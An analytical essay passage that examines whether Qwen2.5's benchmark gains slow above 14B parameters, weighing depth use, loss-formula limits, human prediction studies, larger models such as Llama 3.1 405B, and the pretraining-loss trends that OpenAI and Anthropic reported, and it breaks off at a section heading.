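A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers that represents the token in its context and adds an adjustment to that list. Depth is the number of layers, and width is the length of the list. A developer can enlarge a model by increasing either.

The Qwen Team lists how many layers and attention heads each model has. Attention heads are the components that gather information from earlier tokens. Each width in the table is the number of heads multiplied by the width of one head, which is 64 in the 0.5B model and 128 in the others. *Do Pretraining Optimizer Gains Transfer to KL Distillation?* (2026) gives the same width for the 32B model.

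| Model | Layers | Width | Width divided by layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 24 | 896 | 37 |
| 1.5B | 28 | 1,536 | 55 |
| 3B | 36 | 2,048 | 57 |
| 7B | 28 | 3,584 | 128 |
| 14B | 48 | 5,120 | 107 |
| 32B | 64 | 5,120 | 80 |
| 72B | 80 | 8,192 | 102 |

The models differ in shape as well as size. The 7B model has fewer layers than the 3B model, and the 32B model is no wider than the 14B model. Between 0.5B and 14B, width grew almost sixfold while depth only doubled. Between 14B and 72B, both grew by a factor of about 1.6 or 1.7. Added layers therefore account for more of the growth above 14B than below it, and that growth would improve performance less if the models made poor use of the extra layers.

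In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) skipped one layer of Llama 3.1 70B at a time and measured what changed. Layers in the first half affected much of the later computation. Layers in the second half mattered for predicting the next token, but had little effect on one another or on the prediction of later tokens. The paper concludes that the second half mostly refines the probabilities for the next token. Harder mathematics problems, and questions that require several facts in sequence, did not make the model rely on deeper layers.

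They also compared two Qwen2.5 models, the 1.5B with 28 layers and the 14B with 48. For every pair of layers, they trained a linear formula to predict the larger model's internal state from the smaller one's. Predictions were most accurate for layers at the same relative position, such as halfway through each model. This suggests that the larger model spreads the same kind of computation over more layers instead of adding new steps at the end.

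Csordás and colleagues suggest that diminishing returns to scale may be partly explained by larger models stretching out the same computation. But the two Qwen2.5 models in the comparison, at 1.5B and 14B, both come before the bend. If larger models were already doing this between those sizes, it can't by itself explain why gains would slow only after 14B.

Refining probabilities should also improve the failure decay rate, because this measure excludes the top ten places in the ranking. Layers that adjust only the lower places may raise the score while doing little for reasoning.

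In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) fitted a formula for loss, with separate terms for width and depth, to about 200 data points from the Chinchilla experiments. The loss due to limited depth fell roughly in proportion to 1/depth, and the loss due to limited width roughly in proportion to 1/width. They propose that most layers act like repeated noisy estimates of the same thing, and that the errors partly cancel when the model adds the estimates together. *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026) investigates why layers come to behave so similarly.

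Averaging is inefficient, but it doesn't bend the line by itself. The number of parameters is roughly proportional to width squared times depth. If width and depth both double, the model has about eight times as many parameters, and both kinds of error halve. Error is therefore proportional to size to the power −1/3, which gives a straight line on logarithmic axes. The 1/3 is close to the exponent of 0.348 in the corrected loss formula.

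Uneven changes in shape can still move individual models off the line. From 14B to 32B, Qwen2.5 gained layers but no width, so under this formula the depth error would fall by 25% and the width error would stay the same. From 32B to 72B, the depth error would fall by 20% and the width error by 37.5%. If shape mattered most, the 32B model would do worse than the line predicts, and the 72B model would make up part of the gap.

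Ordinary benchmarks don't show this pattern consistently. On MATH, growth in the odds of a correct answer dips at 32B and then recovers, but on MMLU-Pro it slows again at 72B. The formula is also too simple for these models, because it ignores the feed-forward part of each layer. That part processes each token separately and is twice as wide in the 32B model as in the 14B one.

Experiments on smaller models suggest that extra layers help. McLeish and colleagues found that deeper models had lower loss and higher benchmark scores than shallower ones trained with equal compute. Among their models with about 1 billion parameters, accuracy rose as the number of layers increased from 8 to 18 to 36. But deeper models took longer to train on the same hardware, so a developer who is short of time might reasonably choose a wider one.

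Large models could also fall short if developers built them from smaller ones. In *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, Liew and Kato (2025) enlarged trained models by adding layers or width and then continued training. The longer they had trained the original model, the less the enlarged one gained from further text. This could produce a bend if a developer used the method only for its largest models, but the Qwen Team doesn't report using it.

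### Raising a line without straightening it

Zhan and colleagues predict that better training could return large models to the straight line. Newer models score higher at the same size. Qwen3-32B beats Qwen2.5-72B on 10 of the 15 tests in the Qwen3 report, with less than half as many parameters. But Alibaba changed its methods and also doubled the training text to 36 trillion tokens, so the improvement can't be credited to methods alone.

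But the smaller models improved too. According to the same report, the Qwen3 base models with 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B and 32B parameters perform about as well as the Qwen2.5 models with 3B, 7B, 14B, 32B and 72B, so each matches an older model roughly twice its size. On a logarithmic size axis, this moves the whole curve to the left without changing its shape, so the bend would remain.

The table shows how a model family can improve while its bend remains. The first column of scores repeats the earlier hypothetical task, where the slope halves after 14B. In the second column, better training raises every score by 3%. In the third, it also restores the original slope after 14B.

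| Model size | Older family | All scores 3% higher | 3% higher and straight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 1.500 | 1.545 | 1.545 |
| 14B | 1.658 | 1.707 | 1.707 |
| 32B | 1.678 | 1.729 | 1.750 |
| 72B | 1.699 | 1.750 | 1.793 |

Extending the older family's straight line gives 1.741 at 72B. The 72B model in the second column scores 1.750, which is above that line but still 2.4% below the line through the smaller models of its own family. A forecaster who extended this second line would be just as far off as before. Only the third column supports the prediction that better training removes the bend.

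To tell the two cases apart, we need to compare gains within each family. The next table shows these gains for six tests. SuperGPQA covers graduate-level knowledge, BBH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and EvalPlus is the average score on four coding tests.

| Test | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 79.7 | 83.3 | 81.1 | 83.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | 51.2 | 55.1 | 61.0 | 65.5 |
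| SuperGPQA | 30.7 | 33.6 | 34.3 | 39.8 |
| BBH | 78.2 | 84.5 | 81.1 | 87.4 |
| MATH | 55.6 | 57.7 | 62.0 | 61.6 |
| EvalPlus | 60.7 | 66.3 | 72.2 | 72.1 |

Across all 15 tests, the average gain from 14B to 32B was 4.9 points in Qwen2.5 and 3.8 in Qwen3. Higher scores leave less room for improvement, so the smaller gain in Qwen3 doesn't show that the slowdown got worse. But there is no general sign of recovery, since the odds of a correct answer grew faster in Qwen3 than in Qwen2.5 on seven tests and more slowly on the other eight. The best evidence for a recovery comes from SuperGPQA, where the odds grew by 22% per doubling of size in Qwen3, compared with 12% in Qwen2.5. Growth on that test also didn't slow at the top of the Qwen3 range, going from 17% between 4B and 8B to 16% between 8B and 14B and then 22%. On MMLU-Pro, the odds also grew faster in Qwen3, by 18% compared with 14%, but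 growth within Qwen3 still slowed, from 28% between 4B and 8B to 25% between 8B and 14B and then 18%.

The same distinction applies to the Densing Law, which people often cite as evidence of rapid progress in small models. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) defines a model's capability density as its effective size divided by its actual size. The effective size is the number of parameters that a fixed reference family would need to reach the same score, so a 7B model that performs like a 14B reference model has a density of 2. Among 29 open base models, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. Xiao, Cai and colleagues also found that common compression methods, including distillation, usually lowered density, which is further reason to doubt that distillation automatically raises the scores of the smallest models.

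If density doubled for every model in a family, the family's curve would keep its shape. But a doubling every 3.3 months could quickly hide a bend from anyone who compared new models with an old line. In the hypothetical older family, a 72B model would need a density about 5.1 times higher to reach the straight line's 1.741. At that rate, this would take about eight months, even if the slope at the top stayed low. The Densing Law tracks the best density at each date, whatever the model's size, so it can't show whether large models are catching up with small ones.

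Density doesn't rise on every kind of task. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested factual knowledge in 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. After adjusting for size, accuracy rose by only 0.13 percentage points a month, which was indistinguishable from no change. The Densing Law implies a rise of about 1.3 points a month. Better training doesn't seem to reduce the number of parameters needed to store facts. If factual scores depend mainly on size, uneven training would affect them less, which may be why they follow such a straight line in Qwen2.5. Coding doesn't fit this explanation, because its scores also follow a nearly straight line even though training has improved them a great deal.

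Measuring failure decay rates in Qwen3 would test more directly whether better training straightens the line. Qwen3 has six dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, from 0.6B to 32B. If the slope between 14B and 32B were closer to the slope among the smaller models than it is in Qwen2.5, that would support the prediction. But the test would cover only the lower half of the bend, because the one larger Qwen3 model uses only 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters for each token.

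## Could the bend be a limit that no training would remove?

More data or better training can return the largest models to the straight line only if higher scores are possible. The score may have a maximum, because no system can know which of several good words a human writer picked. Language models may also have a limit on their ability that no training can remove. If only the score has a maximum, models could keep improving after their failure decay rates stopped changing.

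### The score of a perfect predictor

Around 1950, in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, Claude Shannon studied text by counting people's wrong guesses at the next letter of a passage. He also worked out some properties of an ideal predictor. The same approach shows how well any system could do in the Survival Game.

Imagine a model that knows the true probability of every possible next word, given the text so far, and ranks the words by that probability. At any one position, the chance that the human writer's word is in r-th place is the probability of the r-th likeliest word. Over a whole text, therefore,

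P(reference has rank r) = average probability of the r-th likeliest word

The failure count is r − 1, so the perfect predictor's decay rate depends only on how quickly these averages fall as r grows. That is a property of the text, so training cannot change it. No other ranking can have a thinner tail, because the perfect predictor's top k places already hold the k most likely words, which minimizes the chance that the reference ranks lower.

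Suppose that the average probability of the r-th most likely next word falls as r^−1.5. The most likely word is then right 38% of the time, the second 14%, the tenth 1.2% and the hundredth 0.04%. The perfect predictor has a decay rate of 1.5, so its mean failure count is infinite and the study would place it at the Limited Level. Extending a straight line to the Autonomous Level, at 3, would therefore forecast a score that no predictor could reach. This would be true even if half of the positions had only one possible next word, because every failure count above zero would become half as common but the exponent would still be 1.5.

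This limit is strict only for the whole tail. A poor model could exceed it over the fitted range of 10 to 100 failures by wrongly ranking many likely words just outside the top ten, which would make the line steeper.

### How the curve would approach a limit

As models near a maximum score, each doubling of size raises the score less. In the next table, the limit is 1.5 and the 0.5B model starts 0.2 below it. The gap shrinks by 21% with each doubling, as the size term does in the corrected loss formula. The slope is measured on logarithmic axes.

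| Model size | Gap to the limit | Decay rate | Slope from the previous size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.200 | 1.300 | |
| 1.5B | 0.136 | 1.364 | 0.043 |
| 3B | 0.107 | 1.393 | 0.031 |
| 7B | 0.080 | 1.420 | 0.023 |
| 14B | 0.063 | 1.437 | 0.017 |
| 32B | 0.047 | 1.453 | 0.013 |
| 72B | 0.035 | 1.465 | 0.010 |

A line through the 0.5B and 14B scores reaches 1.51 at 72B, which is above the limit. The 72B model scores 3.0% below that line, slightly further below than if the slope had halved after 14B. A maximum score could therefore produce a bend as large as the one the evidence allows.

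But this curve bends from the start, most sharply among the smallest models. A straight line fitted to all seven points has an R² of only 0.93. Zhan and colleagues describe small models as staying on the line and large ones as dropping below it, which fits a nearby limit less well. A limit that models approached more slowly would give a gentler curve, but also a smaller shortfall at 72B.

### What irreducible loss implies

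The size of the irreducible loss gives some idea of how high the decay rate could go. *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation* sets out the bounds that Shannon proved on H, the unpredictability of the text. The upper bound is the sum of q(r) × log(1/q(r)) over all ranks, where q(r) is the share of guesses that succeed at rank r.

We can use this bound to estimate a rough upper limit on the exponent. The corrected loss formula gives an irreducible loss of 1.817, although for a different collection of text from the study's. If the ranks followed a single power law from first place down, the sum would reach 1.817 only with an exponent of about 1.9 or less. In the study's data, however, the distribution is shallower below 10 failures than above. More failures among the top ranks leave room for a steeper tail, so the real limit could be higher.

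Irreducible loss could bend the line much more strongly than a shortage of data. In the corrected formula, the slope of the total loss is 56% lower between 14B and 72B than between 0.5B and 14B, while the slope of the reducible loss is 12% lower. The gap is this large because the loss that size can reduce becomes a small share of the total. This effect alone is enough to cause a severe slowdown if the decay rate follows total loss, but it disappears if the decay rate follows reducible loss. Researchers could find out which loss the decay rate follows by plotting loss against decay rate for the seven Qwen2.5 models.

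They could also test models on text with a known limit. If Qwen2.5-72B generated a lot of text by sampling each token from its own probabilities, no model could predict that text better than the 72B model, and its decay rate would be the maximum. The scores of the six smaller models would show what a family's curve looks like as it approaches a limit. If that curve looked like the one for human text, the case for a maximum score would be much stronger.

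### Do tasks with one right answer stay straighter?

If the variety of good answers causes the bend, tasks with a single right answer should follow a straighter line than open-ended writing. A perfect predictor would always answer a question with one possible answer correctly, so the task itself would not limit the score. This test is an inference from the derivation above, and Zhan and colleagues don't propose it.

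They report that the curve bends on tasks other than coding and the two sets of factual questions. The table is based on the assumption that their forecasts are for these other tasks.

| Task | Acceptable answers | Trend expected from a maximum score | Reported trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, TriviaQA | Usually one | Straight | Among the straightest |
| Coding | Several programs, within strict rules | Some bend | Among the straightest |
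| Web text, patents, academic papers | Many continuations | Bend | Bends |
| Mathematics | One final number, or several written solutions | Straight for numbers, some bend for solutions | Bends |
| Law | One wording for statutes, many for judges' opinions | Straight for statutes, bend for opinions | Bends |

The results for factual questions and open-ended writing fit this explanation. Coding fits only partly, because programmers can choose different names, layouts and methods. For coding to fit fully, these choices would have to be narrower than in prose, not just rarer, because predictable positions leave the exponent unchanged. Narrower choices are plausible when a program has already defined its variables and the language allows only certain symbols next.

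This explanation fits mathematics and law less well. The school mathematics problems have one numerical answer, and the French and Chinese legal texts mostly test whether a model has memorised the exact wording of the law. The variety of good answers therefore can't explain why Qwen2.5-72B is at the Limited Level on those legal texts. If the curves for these tasks also bend, there must be another cause, but the published description groups tasks too broadly to show whether they do.

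The theory in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) leads to a similar division between tasks. It defines a reliability ceiling as the share of uncertainty about an output that the input can resolve. Majumdar proves that no model of any size or design can exceed this ceiling, because processing an input can't add information about the answer.

Suppose that a task has 64 equally common outputs, and that each prompt narrows them to eight equally likely ones. Identifying one output out of 64 takes 6 bits, and the prompt supplies 3, so reliability can be at most 50%. For a factual question with a missing detail, this ceiling is a real limitation that a clearer prompt or a search tool could remove. For a short story, all eight outputs might be excellent, but a writer who always produced one of them would still have a reliability of at most 50%.

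Majumdar recognises this problem for code. Many programs can meet the same specification, so the ceiling is below 100% for reproducing the exact text but can be 100% for passing the tests. The Survival Game uses the exact text, so its maximum score is a limit on matching one writer's choices.

Majumdar also checked which public benchmarks had saturated, meaning that the best scores had stopped spreading apart. All but one of the writing benchmarks showed strong signs of saturation, and most had top scores far below the maximum. The mathematics benchmarks with strong signs of saturation all had nearly perfect top scores. This supports the idea that ambiguous tasks stall earlier. Some question-answering benchmarks, including Natural Questions, had also stalled well below a perfect score, which Majumdar attributes to ambiguity. But Natural Questions has one of the straightest trends in the Survival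 Game, so ambiguity doesn't reliably predict where the decay rate bends.

### People are worse at predicting text

Language models are probably better than people at predicting text, although a low score in the Survival Game can suggest that a model is worse. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022), 60 people read passages from the web and guessed each next token on a website that showed them the right token after every guess. Over 18,530 guesses, the participants were right 29% of the time on average. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, was right 56% of the time, and a model with only 125 million parameters beat every participant.

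Practice made little difference. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and they scored between 26% and 32%. Unfamiliar tokens may have caused part of the difficulty, because the gap narrowed considerably when the researchers counted only whole-word tokens.

In a second experiment, 54 people saw two possible next tokens and estimated how likely each was to be the real one. From these answers, Shlegeris and colleagues estimated that people predict text worse than the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 117 million parameters. They caution that the result is probably partly due to people being bad at stating probabilities, which is separate from how well they know the language.

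People write coherent text despite these scores because writing requires only one reasonable continuation, while prediction requires knowing all the plausible ones and how likely each is. Neither experiment gives a human failure decay rate, since nobody ranked a hundred words at each position. But if people's first guesses are less accurate than a 125-million-parameter model's, a 72B model's low decay rate on web text is no evidence that it writes worse than people do. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that humans may fall short of the Autonomous Level on some tasks.

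The difference has grown since. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) compares models' predictions with how long people take to read each word. As models became better predictors, their predictions at first matched reading times more closely, but beyond a certain point the match got worse. Oh and Linzen attribute this to memory. Llama 3 trained on up to 15 trillion words, while an English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million by age 12. A model is therefore more likely than a person to know that the word after "Elvis Presley was born in the city of" is "Tupelo". It can also repeat a phrase exactly after thousands of intervening words.

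Proper names contribute to the mismatch, and more so in larger models. Some of the gain in decay rate from extra parameters may therefore come from recalling names and facts that few readers know. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) points out that a model that beats people at next-token prediction could still plan poorly, and that models' broader knowledge may distort the comparison with people.

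### Do small changes in a question make tasks too hard?

In Zhan and colleagues' theory of ability, human tasks have a property called criticality, meaning that a slight change in a question can require a completely different answer. One of their examples is Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Mathematicians proved it for some small values of n fairly early, but a proof for all n took centuries. In law, a small difference in behaviour can separate justified self-defence from a crime. On this theory, AI systems memorise answers and search outward from them, so they need enormous numbers of attempts when the right answer is far from any they have memorised.

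The theory borrows from a physics model of a sandpile. Each point on a grid holds grains of sand. When a point has too many, it topples and passes grains to its neighbours, which may topple in turn. One added grain usually does little, but occasionally it starts an avalanche across the whole grid. Zhan and colleagues simulated sandpiles in two, three and four dimensions and found that avalanche sizes roughly followed power laws, as failure counts do. The exponent rose with the number of dimensions. They compare adding dimensions with making a language model larger, because extra dimensions give the pile more connections through which to settle, and extra parameters might add routes from a remembered answer to a new one.

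The simulations show how sandpiles behave, and the link to language models is only an analogy. Zhan and colleagues don't measure how much answers change when questions change, or whether models fail more often when the answers change more. Researchers could measure both by editing one detail at a time in a large set of questions.

The shared power law is weak evidence, because an uneven mix of easy and hard questions is enough to produce one, and so is the variety of words that would fit the same place in ordinary text. The perfect predictor in the toy example has all the information there is about the text, yet its failures also follow a power law. This counts against Zhan and colleagues' reading of the power law as a sign that models imitate without understanding.

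The analogy also fits poorly with the standard theory of this sandpile, in which the exponent for avalanche size stops rising at four dimensions, where it reaches 1.5. If the analogy held in detail, no language model could have a decay rate above 1.5, yet the largest models have decay rates close to 2 on coding.

Criticality may not make a task hard, either. Changing one digit in a sum changes the answer, but a pocket calculator can add the numbers without trial and error. Zhan and colleagues accept that a system that understood a task's mechanism could go straight to the answer. The important question is whether training can produce that understanding, and the sandpile doesn't help answer it. Their theory also doesn't predict a particular size at which gains should start to shrink. In their account, larger models keep getting better at searching, though this takes enormous resources.

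### Small exponents and the "wall"

In *The wall confronting large language models*, Coveney and Succi (2025) argue more broadly that scaling can't deliver reliable systems. They start from the exponents that Kaplan and colleagues measured, which are all below 0.1. With an exponent of 0.1, cutting the error to a tenth takes 10¹⁰ times the resources. For computing power, where the exponent is about 0.05, it takes 10²⁰ times. Monte Carlo simulation, which averages many random trials, has an exponent of 0.5, so the same reduction takes only 100 times the resources, and scientists already consider that demanding.

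Coveney and Succi suggest that the exponents are small because of how the models learn. Neural networks transform simple, bell-shaped random inputs into outputs with many more extreme values. This lets them represent complicated patterns but also makes errors shrink slowly as data grows. Coveney and Succi add that larger datasets contain more coincidental correlations, which a model can learn as if they were real.

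The paper defines a wall as a point beyond which extra resources make results worse, and it describes current scaling as "wall-free, for now", so despite its title it doesn't claim that models have stopped improving. It argues that when a straight line has so small an exponent, further improvement takes too many resources to be practical, which would be true with or without a bend at 32B.

The calculation has a more serious problem, because it treats loss as an error that could fall to zero. Coveney and Succi acknowledge that loss is only a "pseudo-metric" of quality. *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* (Succi, Coveney and Hansen, 2026) replies to critics who raised this objection, arguing that in numerical simulation an error that never reaches zero is a sign that something is wrong with the method. But text, unlike an equation with one solution, can continue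 in more than one way, so even a perfect model would have some loss. A perfect model of a fair coin, for example, has a loss of 0.69 on every toss.

Succi and colleagues also reply to researchers who think the exponents look small only because earlier fits left out the irreducible loss, or floor. They accept that the loss above the floor may fall with an exponent of about 1/3, then calculate the exponent of the total loss, which shrinks towards zero as the floor makes up more of the total. The floor becomes the larger part after roughly a millionfold increase in size if it is 1% of the starting loss, and after only a 729-fold increase if it is 10%. They conclude that large models are well past this point and that further scaling remains unsustainable.

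The mathematics is right, and it describes a real bend. In the corrected loss formula, the exponent of the total loss with respect to size falls from 0.069 at 0.5B to 0.015 at 72B. But only 6% of the 72B model's loss is reducible, so even a perfect model could lower the total by no more than 6%, and no increase in size could halve it. Cutting the part due to limited size to a tenth would take about 750 times as many parameters, which is a large increase but far less than ten billion times as many. How useful that improvement would be depends on the task, since a small gain in accuracy per step can make much longer tasks possible.

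*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that LLMs have other limits, including factual errors and poor use of long inputs. For instance, models that accept 128,000 tokens make effective use of far fewer. Such problems could persist in larger models, but they don't explain why gains would shrink between 14B and 72B in particular.

### Predicting scaling from the statistics of language

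If the structure of language sets the exponents, a theory of that structure might show whether improvement must eventually stop. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) uses two measurable properties of text to calculate how fast loss falls as training data increases.

One is how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as a reader sees more of the preceding text. The remaining uncertainty after n tokens falls towards a minimum as n^−γ. The other is how quickly the statistical connection between two tokens fades with the distance between them, which follows n^−β. A model can learn a connection only if it stands out from the random noise in the training data, and with P tokens of data this noise is proportional to P^−1/2. More data therefore lets the model use connections over longer distances, up to about P^(1/2β)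 tokens. Putting the two together gives

L − H∞ ∝ P^−γ/(2β)

where H∞ is the uncertainty that remains however much earlier text is available.

A hundred times more data makes the noise ten times smaller. If β is 1, the model can then use text ten times further back. Cagnetta and colleagues measured γ at 0.325 for TinyStories, a collection of AI-written short stories. With that γ and a β of 1, each tenfold increase in data would cut the excess loss by 31%. They made their predictions from measured values of both exponents, without adjusting anything to fit the loss curves, and the predictions closely matched the results of training small models on TinyStories and on Wikipedia articles.

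The theory predicts that excess loss keeps following a straight line as long as the theory's assumptions hold. Total loss flattens as it approaches H∞. Loss can also level off earlier if the context window is too short, because the model can't use text beyond it, however much data it trains on. The theory covers only training runs in which data is the bottleneck and the model is large enough, so it can't directly explain a bend in a chart of model size.

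Theories that do include size also predict straight lines, at least up to some size. Succi and colleagues favour a formula in which the exponent is about 4/d, where d is the number of independent directions in which the data varies. The exponent is small when d is large, but it stays constant as models grow. Majumdar derives a law in which the excess loss equals the larger of two errors, one from limited size and one from limited data. With a fixed dataset, that law gives a straight line until the data error becomes the larger one, and then a plateau. A gentle bend like the one in Qwen2.5 would need a different explanation.

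The work by Cagnetta and colleagues suggests a test for a maximum score. Because longer contexts make the next word more predictable, they should raise the decay rate of a perfect predictor. Researchers could score the seven Qwen2.5 models on the same words with 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 words of preceding text. If the bend weakened or moved to larger models as the context grew, a maximum set by the text would be a likely cause. However, large models might also gain more simply because they use long contexts better.

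## Have models larger than 72B kept improving?

Developers have built many models larger than 72B, and the best models of December 2026 are far more capable than Qwen2.5-72B. The explanations of the bend imply different results for these larger models. If there were a hard ceiling near 72B, a larger model trained the same way would be no better. If gains were only slowing, it would be better, but by a smaller percentage for each doubling of size. If the bend came from how developers trained their largest models, the gains from size should recover as data and methods improve.

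To tell these apart, we need models that differ in little except size, and above 72B there are few.

### Llama 3.1 at 8B, 70B and 405B

The cleanest comparison is between the 8B, 70B and 405B versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, which *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes. The step from 70B to 405B is about two and a half doublings. The table applies the corrected loss formula to all three sizes, assuming each was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, as Llama 3 8B was.

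| Model size | Tokens per parameter | Size term | Data term | Data's share of reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 1,875 | 0.173 | 0.032 | 15% |
| 70B | 214 | 0.081 | 0.032 | 28% |
| 405B | 37 | 0.044 | 0.032 | 42% |

The reducible loss falls by 17% per doubling of model size from 8B to 70B and by 15% per doubling from 70B to 405B. The formula has no ceiling on size, so it can't be used to test for one, but it does show how much slowing to expect from a fixed dataset alone. The 405B model was trained on far less text for its size than Qwen2.5-72B, so its gains should shrink a little even if nothing else slowed them.

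The diminishing returns that Zhou and colleagues found between the 90B and 405B LLaMA models fit a slowdown better than a ceiling.

Training can easily outweigh a difference in size like this one. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, listed Mistral Large 2, with 123B parameters, and Llama 3.3 70B as the two best open-weight models on an index of many benchmarks in December 2024. Llama 3.3 70B had therefore overtaken Meta's earlier 405B model. Whatever Meta changed between the two releases outweighed a nearly sixfold difference in size on that index.

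The most direct test would be to measure failure decay rates for the Llama models. Zhan and colleagues stopped at 72B, and nobody appears to have published a rate for a larger language model. Anyone can download Llama 3.1 and obtain its full ranking of tokens, which the public interfaces of closed models don't normally provide. On a task with a slope of 0.03, the 405B model's rate would be 5.4% higher than the 70B model's if the line is straight, 2.7% higher if the slope has halved, and no higher if there is a ceiling. If each rate had an independent error of 1%, the difference would have a standard error of about 1.4%. That is precise enough to distinguish a straight line from a ceiling, but barely enough to distinguish either from a halved slope.

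### Counting the parameters of a mixture-of-experts model

Many of the largest recent models are hard to compare by size because they use a mixture-of-experts design, which gives them two parameter counts. Some layers in these models contain many separate blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them to process each token. The total count includes every expert, while the active count includes only the parameters used for a given token. Qwen3's largest model has 235 billion parameters in total, of which 22 billion are active.

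As Erdil notes, training compute is roughly proportional to active parameters times training tokens, so the active count determines how much compute each token takes. But the model can store what it has learned in any of its experts, so the total parameter count is probably a better guide to how many facts it can hold.

A model can appear to be above or below the trend depending on whether its size is measured by total or active parameters. Suppose a straight line with a slope of 0.03 passes through a decay rate of 1.741 at 72B, and a model with 1 trillion total and 36 billion active parameters has a decay rate of 1.80. The table also includes a compromise between the two counts, their geometric mean (the square root of their product).

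| Way of counting | Size | Rate on the line | Position of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000B | 1.884 | 4.5% below |
| Geometric mean | 190B | 1.792 | 0.4% above |
| Active | 36B | 1.705 | 5.6% above |

The same score could thus support a continued slowdown, a straight line or a strong recovery. These differences are larger than the whole bend in Qwen2.5, so researchers can't use mixture-of-experts models to settle the question unless they work out how to convert one kind of size into the other.

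A single conversion may also become outdated, because the designs keep changing. *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022) predicted that PaLM, a 540B model from Google, would remain the largest dense model, and Llama 3.1 405B is indeed smaller. According to a later note in the essay, the mixture-of-experts models of 2025 barely resemble those of 2021. The newer ones activate many small experts alongside a core that every token uses.

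### Had pretraining stalled by 2025?

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In late 2024 and 2025, researchers argued over whether scaling it up was still worthwhile, and the sizes of the leading models gave some reason for doubt. By Erdil's account, parameter counts rose about a thousandfold from GPT-1 to GPT-3, then another tenfold to about 1.8 trillion in GPT-4. Erdil estimated that later models were smaller, with around 200 billion parameters in GPT-4o and around 400 billion in Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

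These are guesses based on speed and price. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second for $10 per million output tokens, and GPT-4 Turbo at no more than about 55 tokens per second for $30. Erdil warned that the figure for GPT-4o could easily be off by a factor of two.

However, developers could have chosen smaller models even if size still helped. Erdil attributes the smaller models mostly to cost. Demand grew so fast after ChatGPT that running models became a large part of developers' spending, which made it worthwhile to train smaller models on more text. Developers could also distil large models into small ones. And models that write out long reasoning before they answer need to produce tokens cheaply.

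Some prominent researchers doubted that size alone would be enough. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, called 2020 to 2025 "the age of scaling" and said that "it's back to the age of research again, just with big computers". Yann LeCun, then at Meta, said that scaling language models would not be enough to reach human-level AI. Neither claimed in these remarks that larger models had stopped improving. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article on the news site Transformer, quotes both but finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon.

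Much better evidence came in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining losses of 13 of the company's base models since GPT-3.5 (Pachocki, 2026). OpenAI tested them all on the same code from its codebase, which it had kept out of training. *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposed that developers compare their models on pretraining loss and use it to inform shared safety standards.

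The doubters were partly right about the facts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training and from the shift to reasoning models.

The exception was GPT-4.5, which was larger. Its loss was 0.876, compared with 0.904 for GPT-4o. It also scored 137 on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, while GPT-4o scored 127. These differences suggest that size still helped. The reasoning model o3 scored 149 despite a higher loss than GPT-4.5, at 0.902, so someone comparing those two models could conclude that size no longer helped, but the comparison with GPT-4o is closer to a test of size.

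A flat curve over three years is weak evidence about size if the developer wasn't making its base models much larger. The curve also later steepened. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight segments to OpenAI's figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) takes this record as confirmation that pretraining had been advancing without attracting much attention.

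Part of the acceleration could be an artefact of the test. The philosopher Toby Ord objected that OpenAI measures loss on code, which developers have trained recent models on more heavily. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may affect the early part of the curve. OpenAI also admits that the test set is small.

Anthropic's loss figures are a useful check because they come from different models. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by a Chinese technology outlet, loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. It was still 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, then fell to 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and 0.225 for an unreleased model in November. The two companies' figures are on different scales, so only the trends are comparable.

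The loss for Anthropic's models also stopped falling for a time, then fell again. But from April to November 2026 it fell at a rate of 0.043 a year, only about 1.6 times the rate between Claude 1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This supports the view that pretraining hasn't stalled, but gives much less support to a sevenfold acceleration.

Neither record shows the effect of size, because both plot loss against time. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, but compute depends on both parameters and training tokens. Testing for the bend would require parameter counts, which neither company publishes for these models.

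### How much of the progress comes from size?

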